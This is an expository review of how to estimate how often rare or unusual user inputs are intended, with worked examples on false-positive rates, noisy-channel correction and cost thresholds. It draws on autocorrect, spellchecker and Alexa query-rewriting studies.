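# Estimating how often unusual user inputs are intended rather than mistaken

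## What is being estimated, and how a system decides that an input is a mistake

Software that takes input from people has to treat some of it as wrong. A phone keyboard replaces words that look like typos. A bank's fraud filter blocks card payments that don't fit a customer's habits, a moderation system takes down posts, and an AI assistant sometimes answers a more common question than the one the person typed. In many of these cases, the main evidence that the input is wrong is that few people would have entered it. That evidence is weak because people sometimes mean unusual things. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how often they do.

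The name of the journalist Dhruti Shah is an example. In *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, Shah (2024) recalls hearing from a colleague that autocorrect was changing "Dhruti" to "Dorito", the tortilla chip. The two words are the same length and have the same letters in three positions. In two of the other three, the letters are neighbours on a standard English keyboard (u and i, then i and o). A program whose word list contains "Dorito" but not the Sanskrit name could reasonably interpret "Dhruti" as a typing mistake, even though the name was intended.

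### Anomalous inputs and legitimate inputs

"Dhruti" was an *anomalous input*, meaning one that is improbable given what most people enter in the same situation. It was also a *legitimate input*, meaning one that the system should have left alone. An input can have either property without the other, or neither. "Graffe" for "giraffe" is anomalous but not legitimate. Typing "million" for "billion" is usually neither, because it is a mistake that leaves an ordinary sentence.

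A system needs data to judge what most people enter, and that data can be poor. Parents in England and Wales named 2,328 girls Esmae between 2017 and 2021 and only 36 boys Nigel, Cambrian News reported, yet Microsoft's British English dictionary flagged Esmae and accepted less common names. These counts understate how often people type Nigel, since most Nigels were born decades earlier. Even so, thousands of families write Esmae every week, and it was unusual only in the sense that it was missing from the word list. Microsoft has since added hundreds of names and changed how its software recognises likely names that are not on the list, but it concedes that no dictionary can hold every name.

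What makes an input legitimate depends on the field. In typing, and in requests to an assistant, it means that the person *intended* to enter it. In fraud detection it means *honest*, since a thief who buys a television with a stolen card also intends the purchase. In content moderation it means *permitted* by the platform's rules, which people can break intentionally. A rate from one field can show how such measurements behave and where they go wrong, but it is not an estimate for another. For example, a finding that half of all blocked payments were honest cannot be used to estimate how many strange requests to a chatbot were intended.

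Systems also differ in what they do when they suspect a mistake. A *flag* is a system's judgement that an input is probably wrong, whether or not the system acts on it. For example, a word processor flags a word by underlining it in red, but leaves the word unchanged. A *correction* is any action that overrides a flagged input, by changing, blocking, removing or ignoring it. A *false correction* is a correction applied to a legitimate input. Typing research uses the term more narrowly. *Effects of Language Modeling and its Personalization on Touchscreen Typing Performance* (Fowler, Partridge and colleagues, 2015) uses it for cases in which the typed letters were right and autocorrect replaced them with a wrong word. The paper ranks these as more serious than other failures, because someone who has hit every key accurately has good reason to expect those letters on the screen.

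### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose people type 1,000,000 words and mistype 2% of them. A checker flags 95% of the mistakes and 2% of the correct words. It therefore flags 19,000 of the 20,000 mistakes and 19,600 of the 980,000 correct words. Of these 38,600 flags, 51% are on words that the writer meant.

The 2% and the 51% both describe the same 19,600 words. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of legitimate inputs that the system flags, here 2%. The *legitimate share of flags* is the fraction of flagged inputs that were legitimate, here 51%. Engineers more often report its complement, *precision*, which is the fraction of flags that were right. A checker can therefore leave 98% of correct words alone even though about half its warnings are wrong.

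The *base rate of legitimacy* is the fraction of all anomalous inputs, flagged or not, that were legitimate. Suppose there were 50,000 anomalous inputs in total, made up of all 20,000 mistakes and 30,000 correct but rare words. The base rate would then be 60%. This rate most directly answers how often unusual inputs are intended, but it is the hardest of the three to observe because operators keep records of what their systems flagged and seldom of the unusual inputs they let through. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns flags. The legitimate share of flags is lower than the base rate for any checker that flags a larger fraction of the mistakes than of the unusual words people meant. In the example, the share is 51%, compared with a base rate of 60%.

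Publications do not always state which rate they are reporting. The campaign "I Am Not a Typo" found that Microsoft's dictionary flagged 5,492 of 13,532 names given to babies in England and Wales, or 41%, according to Cambrian News. Every name on the list was legitimate, so this is a false-positive rate. It counts each distinct name once, however many children have it, so it does not give the chance that a given person's name will be underlined. It also does not show what share of the dictionary's flags are wrong, because the test contained no mistakes.

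The legitimate share of flags also depends heavily on how many mistakes people make. If people mistype only 0.5% of the million words, the same checker catches 4,750 mistakes and flags 19,900 correct words, and the legitimate share rises from 51% to 81%. Real error rates vary more widely than that. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of a standard textbook, gives estimates from 1–2% for people carefully retyping printed text to 10–15% for web searches.

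| Words mistyped | Mistakes flagged | Correct words flagged | Legitimate share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 51% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 81% |

The odds that a flagged input is legitimate equal the odds that any input is legitimate, multiplied by the false-positive rate and divided by the fraction of mistakes caught. For example, a system might have a 2% false-positive rate and catch 95% of mistakes. If 2% of words are mistyped, the starting odds are 49 to 1, and 49 × 0.02 / 0.95 gives about 1.03 to 1, or a 51% chance that a flagged word is legitimate. If 0.5% are mistyped, the starting odds are 199 to 1, which gives about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall roughly tenfold to keep the legitimate share of flagged inputs the same.

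Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, directly measured how the error rate affects the share of flagged words that are legitimate. The experiment randomly replaced words in Wikipedia text with other real words one keystroke away, with a chance of 1 in 200 per word in one version and 1 in 20 in another. A corrector then used the frequencies of three-word sequences to judge which words looked out of place. At the same setting, it found 77% of the planted errors in each version, but 82% of the words it flagged were legitimate in the version with fewer errors, compared with 31% in the version with more. If the nominal error rates are taken at face value, the false-positive rate was about 1.8% in both. A model of three-word sequences is crude by present standards, and a better one would flag fewer legitimate words, but the share of flagged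 words that are legitimate would still depend on the error rate.

Moving a rate from one setting to another in this way assumes that the proportions of legitimate and mistaken inputs change while inputs of each kind look the same as before. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula for updating a probability when the proportions change, under the same assumption. People typing in a hurry plausibly make different slips as well as more of them, so the table above is best read as illustrating the direction and rough size of the effect.

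### From the input to the intention

To decide whether a single input is a mistake, many correctors use the *noisy-channel model*, which researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM applied to spelling correction around 1990. The model treats typing as a transmission. The person intends a word *w*, the channel (fingers, keyboard, uncertain spelling) may distort it, and the system receives the string *x*. The corrector then tries to infer *w* from *x*.

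The derivation takes one step. The probability that someone both intends *w* and produces *x* is P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*), where P(*x* | *w*) means the probability of producing *x* given that the intention was *w*. The same joint probability is P(*x*) × P(*w* | *x*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*x*) gives Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*x*)

The system compares candidate intentions for one received string, *x*, so P(*x*) is the same for all of them and can be ignored. The probability of an intention given the string is therefore proportional to how common the intention is, multiplied by how likely it is to produce that string.

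Suppose people intend a rare word once per million words. They intend a common word once per thousand words, and mistype it as the rare one 1 time in 500. In a million words, they intend the common word 1,000 times and mistype it as the rare word twice. The rare word therefore appears about three times, including the one time it was intended, so the chance that the writer intended it when it appears is one in three.

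That figure holds for the average user. Suppose someone uses the rare word once per thousand words, perhaps because it is their surname. A million of their words contain 1,000 intended uses and the same two slips, so the chance that they meant it is 1,000 in 1,002, or 99.8%. The correct conclusion is the opposite of the one for the average user, even though the string and the keyboard are the same. A system that applies the average to everyone will be wrong about this writer almost every time. Its average error rate can therefore be low while its *per-person error rate*, the fraction of one person's legitimate inputs that it falsely corrects, is high for some people.

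Even a small amount of personal data changes the estimate considerably. Fowler and colleagues combined word frequencies from the general population with those from the individual's own past writing, which they gave a weight of 20%. In the example above, that mixture would put the frequent user's rate for the rare word at about 200 uses per million words, against two slips, and so raise the probability that the user meant it from one in three to about 99%. The first occurrence remains difficult because there is no history to draw on.

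Jurafsky and Martin use real word frequencies to work out what someone meant by typing "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word meaning muscular strength, and it differs from "the" by one letter. After "two of", "the" has a probability of 0.48, and the chance of typing it as "thew" is about 7 in a million. "Thew" has a probability of about 1 in 10 million in that position, and they assume that people type an intended word correctly 95% of the time. Multiplying each word's probability by the chance that it would be typed as "thew" gives "the" a score about 35 times higher, so the probability that the writer meant "thew" is below 3%. If typing slips of every kind were fifty times rarer, "thew" would score slightly higher than "the".

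The "situation" in the definition of an anomalous input enters the calculation through P(*w*), which can depend on the neighbouring words. In Jurafsky and Martin's other example, a writer typed "acress" between "versatile" and "whose". Based on word frequencies alone, "across" is slightly more probable than "actress" as the intended word, but "versatile actress whose" is about 210 times as probable as "versatile across whose".

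On a touchscreen, the received string is uncertain because the phone registers points of contact and has to infer keys from them. Sivek and Riley (2022), in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, describe how Google's phone keyboard scores each candidate word by adding two logarithms. One comes from the distance between each touch and the centre of the key the word would require, and the other from the probability of the word given the words before it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so this is the same product of likelihood and frequency.

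People seem to do something similar when they listen. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which listeners heard implausible sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Listeners more often supplied the missing "to" when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. Wu and Cai propose that a listener models both what the particular speaker is likely to mean, which corresponds to P(*w*) above, and how reliably the speaker's words match that meaning, which corresponds to P(*x* | *w*). A listener or a program can misjudge either. If they expect someone to make errors, they will override more of that person's literal statements, including ones the person meant.

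The noisy-channel rule overcorrects when used without further safeguards. Any rare word that closely resembles a common one is at risk, especially names. Wilcox-O'Hearn's corrector changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Lucia" to "Lucian", and it repeated these errors because an article that mentions a name once tends to mention it often. Large language models are much better at estimating what people are likely to write, but the problem remains. *KeySense* (2026), which describes a typing system built on a language model, reports that the system's decoder still struggles with words outside its vocabulary, such as names and slang, especially the first time they appear.

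### When a correction is worth the risk

A probability is not yet a decision. If there is a one-in-three chance that the writer meant the rare word, whether to change it depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *q* be the probability that the input is legitimate, C_m the cost of leaving a mistake in place, and C_f the cost of a false correction. Assume that the right action costs nothing. Correcting then has an expected cost of *q* × C_f, because it does harm only if the input was legitimate. Leaving the input alone has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_m. Correcting is the cheaper option when

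*q* × C_f < (1 − *q*) × C_m,

and rearranging for *q* gives

*q* < C_m / (C_m + C_f).

The general form of this threshold comes from Elkan's paper. If a false correction is exactly as bad as an uncorrected mistake, the threshold is 50%, so the system should choose the more likely explanation and replace the rare word for the average user. If a false correction is three times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and the system should leave the same word alone, even though it is still more likely than not a typing error.

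Designers usually build this in as a margin by which the best alternative must beat the typed word before the system replaces it. When there are only two explanations, the margin is equivalent to a threshold on *q* set by how bad each error is, since *q* < 25% means that the alternative is more than three times as probable as the typed word. Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues (2017), in *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers*, describe such a margin in a Google keyboard, with an extra penalty for changing a string that is already a valid word. Their example is a keyboard that turns "you're far" into "you're fat". Five years later, according to Sivek and Riley, Gboard autocorrected in most languages whenever the alternative had the higher combined score, unless separate conditions ruled the correction out. By itself, a rule with no margin treats the two errors as equally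 bad. Fowler and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.7 for the replacement word, which treats a false correction as a little over twice as bad as a missed mistake.

A more cautious corrector misses more errors. In the version of Wilcox-O'Hearn's test with a nominal 1 error in 200 words, making the corrector favor the typed word much more strongly cut the share of flagged words that were legitimate from 82% to 39%. It also cut the share of planted errors the corrector found from 77% to 41%.

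Research on grammar correction generally treats a false correction as worse than a missed error. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard benchmarks, which use texts by learners of English, weight precision above recall (the fraction of errors found) for this reason. Language models do poorly by this standard because they tend to rewrite correct sentences to make them more fluent. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) addresses this by putting each proposed edit to a vote and discarding those with too little support. Raising the threshold for support leaves fewer needless changes.

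In fraud detection, by contrast, wrongly accepting an input is often the more expensive error, and Elkan notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one loses it $20 in customer goodwill, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment, approving a fraudulent one is therefore $1,020 worse than refusing it, and refusing an honest one is $40 worse than approving it. The bank should approve the payment only if the probability that it is honest is at least 1,020 / 1,060, or about 96%. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 60%.

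Each cost in this calculation is how much worse the wrong action is than the right one, measured from the same baseline. It is easy to mix baselines, as in a well-known dataset of German loan applications that Elkan discusses. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The costs in this calculation are also the bank's own. A traveller whose only card stops working abroad might put the cost of a false correction far above $40, and the formula doesn't determine whose estimate to use.

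A high share of legitimate inputs among a system's corrections is not always a sign of a malfunction, though it always burdens the people affected. A system that follows the rule corrects only inputs whose probability of being legitimate is below the threshold, so if its probabilities are accurate, the legitimate share of its corrections must also be below the threshold. For a keyboard with C_f at three times C_m, a legitimate share of 40% would therefore mean that something is wrong with either the probabilities or the values of C_f and C_m that the designers really used. On Elkan's figures, a bank's filter for $1,000 payments could be working as the bank wants even if 90% of the payments it refused were legitimate.

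### How researchers find out what the person meant

Calculating any of the three rates requires knowing which inputs were legitimate. The procedure for deciding this is called the *reference standard*. In a simulation, the experimenter plants the errors and so has a list of them, as in Wilcox-O'Hearn's test. Even that list was incomplete, because the Wikipedia text already contained misspellings, which the test counted as correct. With real users, researchers have relied on five other procedures.

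- **Undoing.** If a person reverses a correction, researchers take the original input to have been intended.
- **Asking.** The system or an investigator puts the question to the person whose input it flagged.
- **Appeal.** The person contests the correction, and a reviewer decides whether it should stand.
- **Expert review.** Specialists examine flagged inputs and judge which were errors, often without contacting the person who made them.
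- **Randomised comparison.** The operator switches corrections on for some users and off for others, or gives them different versions, and compares how the groups fare.

These do not measure the same thing. Sivek and Riley track the proportion of words that people change after first entering them, to approximate the keyboard's error rate. They note that this measure misses errors people overlook or decide not to fix, and counts changes made because someone thought of a better word. A record of undone corrections can therefore underestimate or overestimate false corrections. Appeals also miss cases, since they come only from people who noticed the correction and thought it worth contesting.

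Undoing and appeals both yield a *reversal rate*, the fraction of corrections that someone later undoes, which means little unless its denominator is stated. If a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals and reviewers restore 200 posts, the reversal rate is 2% of all removals and 40% of appealed ones. Neither figure is the legitimate share, because nobody has checked the 9,500 removals that users did not appeal.

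A randomised comparison avoids these gaps by measuring average effects instead of judging individual cases. Sivek and Riley randomly assigned Gboard users to the existing keyboard or a modified one and compared typing speed and the proportion of words changed. More recently, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, used live experiments of this kind at Google to evaluate language models that correct typing on phones. Such a test can show that one version serves people better on average, but not which corrections were false or whether most of the false ones affected the same few users.

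## Typing: what simulations and undo records show about autocorrection

In a simulation, researchers can tell exactly which autocorrections were false because they know the intended word before the program types it. Fowler and colleagues ran one on publicly released emails from employees of the energy company Enron. They chose 90 people who had each written more than 1,500 words, used the emails of 45 to tune the keyboard, and tested it on those of the other 45, which totaled about 1.2 million words.

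For each letter of an email, the simulator drew a touch point at random from a bell curve centred on the right key, with a standard deviation of just under 2 mm. The keys were about 6 mm wide, so 12.8% of touches landed on the wrong key and 38.4% of words had at least one wrong letter. The keyboard software then ranked possible words with the noisy-channel model. It typed the top-ranked word if its probability was above a threshold, and otherwise left the letters as they were. With the threshold at 0.7, the share of wrong words fell from 38.4% to 5.7%, and to 4.6% when the software also learned from each person's earlier emails.

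Tests with real typists give similar totals. Ouyang and colleagues compared three versions of Google's software by having people copy English sentences on a phone, quickly and without fixing anything. Between 5.1% and 6.3% of the tapped words came out wrong, depending on the version. The researchers did not report how many of those errors were false corrections, which the simulation can count.

### Fixing more typos and spoiling more correct words

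Fowler and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 0.95. At 0, the software always typed its highest-scoring word. False corrections, which replace a correct word with a wrong one, then exceeded 3.5% and made up nearly half of the remaining errors.

Raising the threshold from 0 at first reduces both false corrections and total errors. Total accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 0.6, which is roughly the chance that the typed letters were right (61.6% of words had no wrong letter). Below that point, the software sometimes replaces letters that are more likely to be right than the replacement. Above it, raising the threshold prevents more false corrections but leaves more typos in the text, and accuracy falls to around 88% at a threshold of 0.95. The researchers chose 0.7, which lowered accuracy slightly from its peak and brought false corrections below 1%.

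Those figures come from part of the tuning set. On the test set, false corrections were 0.70% with the general language model and 0.39% with the personalised one. The paper's conclusion says the threshold cut the rate from 3.5% to 0.7%, but those two rates come from different groups of people. Within the same group, the rate fell from more than 3.5% to less than 1%.

The paper does not say what these are percentages of, but only all words fits the published accuracy curve. The 3.5% is nearly half of the errors, so a little over 7% of all words would be wrong, which is consistent with the curve's range of 88% to 93% accuracy. If the percentages were of correctly typed words only, total errors would be below 5% and accuracy would be above the top of the graph. With all words as the denominator, the other rates follow approximately from the published totals.

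| Setting | False corrections, of all words | Of correctly typed words | Of all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold (tuning set) | over 3.5% | about 6% | 8–9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.70% | 1.1% | about 2% |
| Threshold 0.7, personalised | 0.39% | 0.6% | about 1% |

The last column is the legitimate share of corrections. It is low partly because the simulated typist makes so many real typos for the software to fix. The simulation's error rate is 12.8% of letters, while Ouyang and colleagues cite 8–9% for real touchscreen typing. If someone mistyped only 5% of words and the software still changed 1.1% of the correct ones, nearly a fifth of its corrections would be false. That probably overstates the problem, since a careful typist's touches land closer to the middle of the keys and give the software better evidence that the letters are right. Still, the 2% should not be read as a general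 property of autocorrect.

### What the simulated typist never does

The simulated typist always intends to type the word in the email, never adds or drops a letter, always hits the space bar when it should, and never goes back to change anything. If an Enron employee misspelled a word, the misspelling counts as the intended word.

Leaving out spelling mistakes affects the choice of threshold. Someone who types "forword" for "forward" may have hit the middle of every key they aimed at, so the touches strongly support the wrong string. A high threshold would leave more of these mistakes uncorrected, and the simulation doesn't count them. The simulation also treats the space bar as reliable, but *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes people hitting it by accident in the middle of a word, which triggers autocorrect on the fragment and inserts a word they didn't want. This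 is not a false correction in the strict sense, because the fragment was itself a slip, but the person still has to remove the unwanted word.

Newer models are more realistic. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) simulate typists who misspell words one syllable at a time, misspell rare words more often, and proofread with limited memory. They use the model to study when people pick words from the suggestion bar. Pairing a similar simulated typist with autocorrect could show how many false corrections go unnoticed, which Fowler's simulation could not.

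The results also varied between people. Learning from past emails reduced word errors for 42 of the 45 test users, by between 2.9% and 30.9% of their previous error rate. For the other three, the share of words right fell from 91.4% to 89.3%, from 91.5% to 91.1% and from 92.9% to 92.7%. All three had below-average accuracy before personalisation. Fowler and colleagues note that each had supplied fewer than 1,500 words of past email and suggest waiting for more text before personalising. That may be sensible, but the average user had supplied only 1,429 words, so a short history can't be the whole explanation. These results cover errors of every kind, and the paper does not report false corrections for each user.

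### Google's live measure

On a real phone, there is no record of the words people meant to type. Google's main substitute is the *words modified ratio* (WMR), the proportion of words that people change after committing them, usually by pressing space. If someone commits 1,000 words and goes back to change 50, the ratio is 5%, even if some of the 50 were changes of mind and the person missed other errors.

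Sivek and Riley used the ratio to test a version of Gboard that learned where each person tends to touch each key. The logs recorded events such as committed words, autocorrections and edits, but not the text. Every group had at least 90 million words, and the comparison group for British English had 12 billion. Relative to the existing keyboard, the change in the ratio ranged from −1.88% (British English) to +0.22% (Mexican Spanish), while typing speed rose by 0.2% to 0.6%.

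Sivek and Riley attribute the gains largely to fewer wrong autocorrections and fewer missed ones. This is plausible given how the software works, but the ratio can't confirm it because it counts both kinds of error together. A change that fixed ten more typos and spoiled eight more correct words would probably lower the ratio, and so count as an improvement, even though it produced more false corrections. Turning autocorrect off for a random group of users would isolate its effect, but Sivek and Riley say they could not do this because typing would become so much worse that Google would consider it harmful to users.

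Google usually publishes only relative changes in the ratio, but *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also gives its absolute level, which is between 4.5% and 7% in the five regional varieties of English, Spanish and Portuguese tested. The paper describes replacing the word-sequence statistics in Gboard with a small neural network. In live tests with between 0.85 million and 14 million users per variety, the ratio fell by 0.26% to 1.19% in relative terms. The largest drop was therefore equivalent to about five to eight fewer changed words in every 10,000.

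People can't undo more words than they change, so the absolute range implies that at most 4.5% to 7% of committed words could be undone autocorrections. This limit is too high to be useful, because autocorrect changed only about 3% of words in the experiment described next. If Gboard intervenes about as often, people could undo every autocorrection without reaching the limit. The definition of the ratio is also slightly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues first describe it as covering words changed after they are committed, and later as also covering words changed during typing, which would add typos that people fix before autocorrect has acted.

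Google's logs record both autocorrections and edits, so the company could presumably calculate what fraction of autocorrections people reverse. No keyboard maker appears to have published that figure.

### What people do about a wrong autocorrection

The closest published figures come from *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020). The researchers recruited 170 people through Amazon's crowdwork site and kept the data of 150, each of whom copied 30 short phrases on their own phone. They supplied their own autocorrect, so they could log every change and compare it with the phrase being copied. The software was fairly crude and replaced words it flagged as misspelled with common ones no more than two letter changes away.

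It made 1,238 autocorrections, of which about 87 (7%) were wrong. The participants responded to the wrong ones as follows.

| What the participant did | Share of wrong autocorrections |
|---|---|
| Left the wrong word in place | 36% |
| Noticed at once and undid the change by backspacing | 30% |
| Corrected it by backspacing after typing one more word | 12% |
| Corrected it in some other way | 22% |

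Counting only immediate undos would have caught fewer than a third of the wrong autocorrections, while counting every later repair would have caught 64%. Each repair took 5.5 seconds on average, which gives people in a hurry a reason to leave the error.

The 7% overstates the share of autocorrections that changed a correctly typed word, because it also includes typos that the software changed into a different wrong word. For example, one participant trying to type "should" entered "sholid", which became "solid". Alharbi and colleagues do not separately count false corrections, where the typed word was exactly right, but an upper limit can be calculated from their data. In 52% of the wrong autocorrections, the intended word was closer to what the person had typed than to the replacement. This group includes every false correction, since a correctly typed word is identical to the intended one.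 False corrections were therefore at most 52% of 7%, or 3.6% of all autocorrections. This limit is consistent with the roughly 2% implied by Fowler's simulation, although the two studies used very different software and typists.

Some differences between the copying task and ordinary messaging could raise the rate of unnoticed errors. The participants earned $1 for about nine minutes' work, 60% said they had typed as fast as possible, and errors in someone else's sentence would not embarrass them. Other differences could lower the rate, since participants could check their typing against the correct text on the screen, while people writing messages can only rely on their memory of what they meant. Copying also involves no changes of mind, which makes the results cleaner but less like the edits in a real log.

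People overlook wrong autocorrections even in messages they care about. In interviews reported in *Auto-Cucumber* (Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, 2022), one participant recalled autocorrect changing "dear" to "dead" in greetings to a family group, and another recalled it replacing a surname with slang in a group chat. Both found out after sending the messages. An undo record would show these corrections as accepted. Software that revises earlier words could make such oversights more common. Ouyang and colleagues describe a keyboard that changes "food" to "good" when the next word is "luck". They suggest allowing such changes only for recent words and at very high confidence, since a wrong one could be especially frustrating and slow to fix.

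Alharbi and Stuerzlinger's main experiment measured frustration. Twenty students typed 30 phrases each. Five students had no autocorrect, five had a perfect version, and ten had versions designed to fail on 10% or 20% of the typos they acted on. The perfect version was the least frustrating, while no autocorrect and the 20% version were the most frustrating. The software failed only on words that people had already mistyped and never changed a correct one, so the study shows how people feel about bad repairs but can't be used to compare the harm of a false correction with that of a missed typo. Each group also had only five people.

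Ninety percent of the students normally had autocorrect on, but most did not know how to turn it off on their own phones. Leaving it on is therefore weak evidence that they were happy with its corrections.

### Words that a spellchecker doesn't know

Checking words against a dictionary doesn't show which ones people meant either. In *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018) logged 12 people's everyday messages for 28 days, with autocorrect off. They counted any finished word missing from the keyboard's dictionary as an error, and found an average of 1.98 errors per typing session.

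An average session had 34 keystrokes, about a fifth of them backspaces, which leaves enough letters for five or six words. About a third of the words were flagged, which seems too many to all be mistakes, since the participants typed slowly and often stopped to fix things. Many of the flagged words were probably names, slang or words from another language. That would also explain why 60% of them had no close match in the dictionary, although a badly mangled word wouldn't have one either. The researchers did not record the text, to protect the participants' privacy, so nobody can check.

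No published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to give the false-positive rate of a widely used spellchecker on ordinary text, such as emails, messages or documents that people wrote for their own purposes. Tests of dictionaries against lists of names do not measure this rate.

The nearest substitute is a study of Zarma, a West African language with few digital resources. *Grammatical Error Correction for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) compares four correctors on sentences that contain errors. The rule-based corrector wrongly flagged 2.5% of correct words and found every error. The three language models wrongly flagged between 4.2% and 15.3%, and the worst of them, a small version of Google's Gemma, found only 76% of the errors.

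If those rates carried over to text with mistakes in 2% of words, about 55% of the rule-based checker's flags and about 91% of Gemma's would be on correct words. It is unclear whether they would carry over, because the researchers tested only sentences with errors, and a model rewriting a faulty sentence may change correct words near the error that it would otherwise leave alone.

### What an undo record can bound

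Suppose a keyboard maker did publish the fraction of autocorrections that people undo, and call it *u*. To get from *u* to *q*, the fraction of autocorrections that were false, two more numbers are needed. One is *d*, the fraction of false corrections that people notice and undo. The other is *e*, the fraction of all other autocorrections that they undo anyway, for example because they decide to rephrase. Then

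*u* = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *e*,

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*u* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*).

Suppose people immediately undo 2% of autocorrections. If they undo only false ones, and immediately undo 30% of those, as participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study did with wrong autocorrections generally, then 2 / 30, or 6.7%, of autocorrections were false. If they also undo 1% of the others because they decide to rephrase, the estimate falls by about half, to 1 / 29, or 3.4%. The 30% is itself uncertain because it rests on about 87 events. Sampling error alone could put it between roughly 20% and 40%, which would make the first estimate 5% to 10%.

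Counting only the cases where someone restores exactly what they first typed would exclude most of the rephrasing. It would give a reasonable minimum for the share of autocorrections that were false, though an imperfect one because people sometimes restore a misspelling they believe is right. Undo records alone can't give a useful maximum, because an unnoticed false correction looks the same in the log as a good one.

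Finding those cases means examining corrections that nobody undid. Some search engines already check random samples in a similar way. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a corrector for Chinese search queries that its developers tested for ten days in September 2025 on 4.2% of a search service's traffic. Annotators examined randomly chosen queries and found a misspelling rate of 0.86% with the new corrector and 2.58% with the old one. This method catches misspellings that users never fixed. But the published rate does not show how many correct queries the software changed, and annotators who see only a query's text may mistake an unusual but intended query for a misspelling.

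## Voice assistants: randomised tests of rewriting what people said

Google would not switch autocorrect off for a random group of phone users, but Amazon ran the equivalent test on its voice assistant, Alexa. Since about 2019, Alexa has reworded some spoken requests before acting on them. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works and what happened when Amazon introduced it.

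In one example, someone asks for the band Imagine Dragons and the speech recogniser transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons". Without rewriting, Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. With rewriting, it plays the band. The recogniser made that mistake, but people also make mistakes, such as asking for "bazzi angel" when they want the song "Beautiful" by Bazzi. For a voice assistant, a false correction replaces a request that the person meant and the recogniser transcribed correctly.

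### How Alexa learns what to replace

The system starts with three months of logs from millions of customers. It groups one customer's requests to one device into a session if consecutive requests are no more than 45 seconds apart. People often rephrase a request that fails, and the designers treat the wording that finally works as evidence of what they wanted.

The software converts each request into a structured interpretation, so that different phrasings of the same request count together. It then labels a session a failure if the person's last word was "stop" or something similar, or if they gave up after Alexa could not do what they asked, and labels every other session a success. Someone who lets the wrong song play therefore counts as satisfied, much as an unnoticed autocorrection counts as accepted in a keyboard's log.

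Together, the sessions form an *absorbing Markov chain*, a model in which each step has a fixed probability and certain states, here success and failure, end the sequence. For an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the system calculates

score(*t*) = N(*s*, *t*) × P(success | *t*),

where N(*s*, *t*) is the expected number of times that a session starting at *s* visits *t*, and P(success | *t*) is the probability that the session ends successfully right after *t*. The score is therefore the fraction of sessions starting at *s* that end successfully with *t* as the last request. The original wording competes on the same terms, and the system leaves it alone if it has the highest score.

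Suppose 100 sessions start with the same request. In 30, the person is content with the result, in 40 they switch to a particular alternative wording and are content with that, and in 30 they give up. The original scores 0.30 and the alternative 0.40, so the system will replace the request.

The winning replacements go into a single lookup table for all users, which the system updates daily. One entry changes "play babe shark" to "play baby shark". When a request matches an entry, Alexa acts on the replacement as if the person had said it.

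### What the tests measured

Before launch, annotators judged 5,679 distinct rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. Rewrites that improved the customer's experience outnumbered those that made it worse by 12.0 to 1. Accurate rewrites outnumbered inaccurate ones by about 14 to 1, so some accurate rewrites presumably made no difference. A neural network trained on people's rephrasings was accurate on 55.2% of the same requests.

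These judgements are about what people usually mean. In the published examples of good rewrites, "play rumer" became "play rumor by lee brice", and "play a. b. c." became "play the alphabet song". But Rumer is also a British singer, and "ABC" is a Jackson 5 song. An annotator who sees only the words can't tell which customers wanted the singer or the Jackson 5 song.

Amazon then compared rewriting with no rewriting in live use for over two weeks. Rewriting reduced the defect rate, the fraction of interactions that went wrong, by more than 30%. Amazon used a machine-learning model to classify interactions as defective or not, based on the request and Alexa's response. It trained that model on a fairly small set of annotated examples, according to *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the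 paper.

The comparison is good evidence that rewriting helped overall. But the 30% is a net figure, like the changes in Google's words modified ratio, and Amazon did not publish the rates behind it. If 40 of every 100 requests failed without rewriting and 28 failed with it, rewriting might have fixed 12 and spoiled none, or fixed 20 and spoiled 8. In the second case, rewriting spoiled 13% of the 60 requests that would have succeeded without it.

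Three months after launch, the researchers recalculated the ratio of helpful to harmful rewrites, this time from live traffic. They compared the defect rate with and without each distinct rewrite, and counted the rewrite as helpful if the rate was significantly lower with it and harmful if it was significantly higher (threshold *p* = 0.01). The ratio was 11.8, so about 8% of the rewrites that made a significant difference were harmful.

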